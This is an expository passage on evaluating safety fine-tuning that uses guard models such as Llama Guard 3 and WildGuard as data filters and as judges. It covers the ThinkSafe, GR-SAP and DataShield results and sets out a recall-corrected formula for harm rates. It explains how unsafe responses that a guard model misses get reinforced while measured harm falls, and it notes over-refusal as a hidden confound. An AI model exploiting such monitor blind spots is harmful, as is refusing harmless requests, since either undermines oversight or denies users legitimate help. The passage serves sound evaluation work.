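Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and the guard model flags 36 of them. After fine-tuning on responses that the guard model accepted, the model gives 12 unsafe responses, and the guard model flags only 2. The measured rate of unsafe responses falls from 36 to 2 percent, while the true rate falls from 40 to 12 percent. The model has become safer, but by less than the measured rate suggests. The number of unsafe responses that the guard model misses rises from 4 to 10, because such responses passed the filter and the model learned from them.

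Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to filter ThinkSafe's training data and to grade harmful responses. They repeated the experiment with WildGuard as the filter, keeping Llama Guard 3 as the judge, to check whether the results depended on the filter. The table gives the combined safety score, where lower is better, and the share of responses to harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 had rejected in the original data.

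| Model | Rejected by Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 as filter | WildGuard as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.84% | 29.65% | 29.81% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.29% | 17.38% | 16.97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35% | 5.05% | 4.86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16% | 4.50% | 5.05% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.86% | 42.20% | 43.16% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 2.93% | 29.46% | 28.52% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.48% | 19.09% | 19.26% |

Changing the filter changed every score by less than one percentage point. Lee and colleagues conclude that ThinkSafe works because of its refusal instruction and did not overfit to one guard model. The conclusion about the refusal instruction seems right. Llama Guard 3 rejected about 1 in 600 of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts, so changing the filter could hardly have changed the training data. R1-Distill-1.5B is a better test because Llama Guard 3 rejected about an eighth of its responses,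 and the choice of filter made little difference there too.

The rerun therefore makes it unlikely that the gains came from training on Llama Guard 3's particular choices. It does not show that Llama Guard 3 graded the finished models correctly, because any kind of unsafe response that it misses would go undetected in both versions of the experiment. Keeping the filter and changing the judge would have been the more useful check, and it requires no new training because another guard model can grade the saved responses.

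GR-SAP has a related weakness because WildGuard graded the harmful responses in all of the paper's main results, including the comparison between deleting and revising flagged training examples. For Llama 3, the average harmful-response rate was 5.99 percent when Fang and colleagues left the flagged responses in, 4.99 percent when they deleted them, and 0.58 percent when they revised them into refusals. The corresponding rates for OLMo 2 were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.50 percent.

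This is the most direct evidence so far on what deleting examples with a guard model achieves, and the gain is small. Safety examples made up a tenth of the training mix in each case, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Revision produced a much larger gain, but this may partly reflect over-refusal, which WildGuard's harm label would count as safe.

A second guard model is useful as a judge only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely when both were trained on similar data. A general-purpose model may be a better judge. In the Qwen Team's reinforcement learning experiment, one labeled many responses unsafe that WildGuard had labeled safe.

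### Designing a sound test

The ablation described earlier compares a model trained on the full dataset with one trained without the flagged examples. To separate the effect of the guard model's choices from the effect of having less data, a developer should also train a third model on the dataset with the same number of examples removed at random. This control matters most when the filter removes a large share of the data, as with the 20 percent rule. Matching the randomly removed examples to the flagged ones by length also helps, since a filter that mostly removes long answers may owe some of its effect to their length. All three models should get the same number of training steps.

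More safety data does not always help, even when every example is supposed to be good. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of GR-SAP's safety examples from 10 to 30 percent, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak after mathematics training rose from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. They suggest that the extra data introduced noise. Alternatively, the difficult examples may have run out, leaving a larger share of easy ones.

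The judge should be a different model from the filter, preferably from a different developer. People should also label a sample of the responses, including some that the judge considered safe. If the judge has recall r and false positive rate f on these responses, and the true harmful-response rate is h, the measured rate is

m = rh + f(1 − h),

which gives

h = (m − f) / (r − f).

Suppose a judge with a false positive rate of 2 percent flags 5 percent of the filtered model's responses. The true rate of harmful responses is about 3.4 percent if the judge's recall is 90 percent, but about 7.9 percent if its recall is 40 percent. To measure recall, people have to label each trained model's own responses, because filtering may remove the kinds of harm that the judge recognizes best and so lower its recall. When the flagged rate is close to the false positive rate, the estimate is very uncertain,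 and people need to label many more responses.

The test also needs enough prompts. An 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between harmful-response rates of 10 percent and 5 percent requires about 430 prompts per model, though using the same prompts for both models can reduce this number. With 30 prompts, one response changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show how much of a difference comes from randomness in training.

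The developer should measure over-refusal and usefulness as well as harm on the topics where the filter deleted the most data. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained on DataShield's safest examples often gave fewer harmful responses than the original models, but did not test whether those models also refused more harmless requests.
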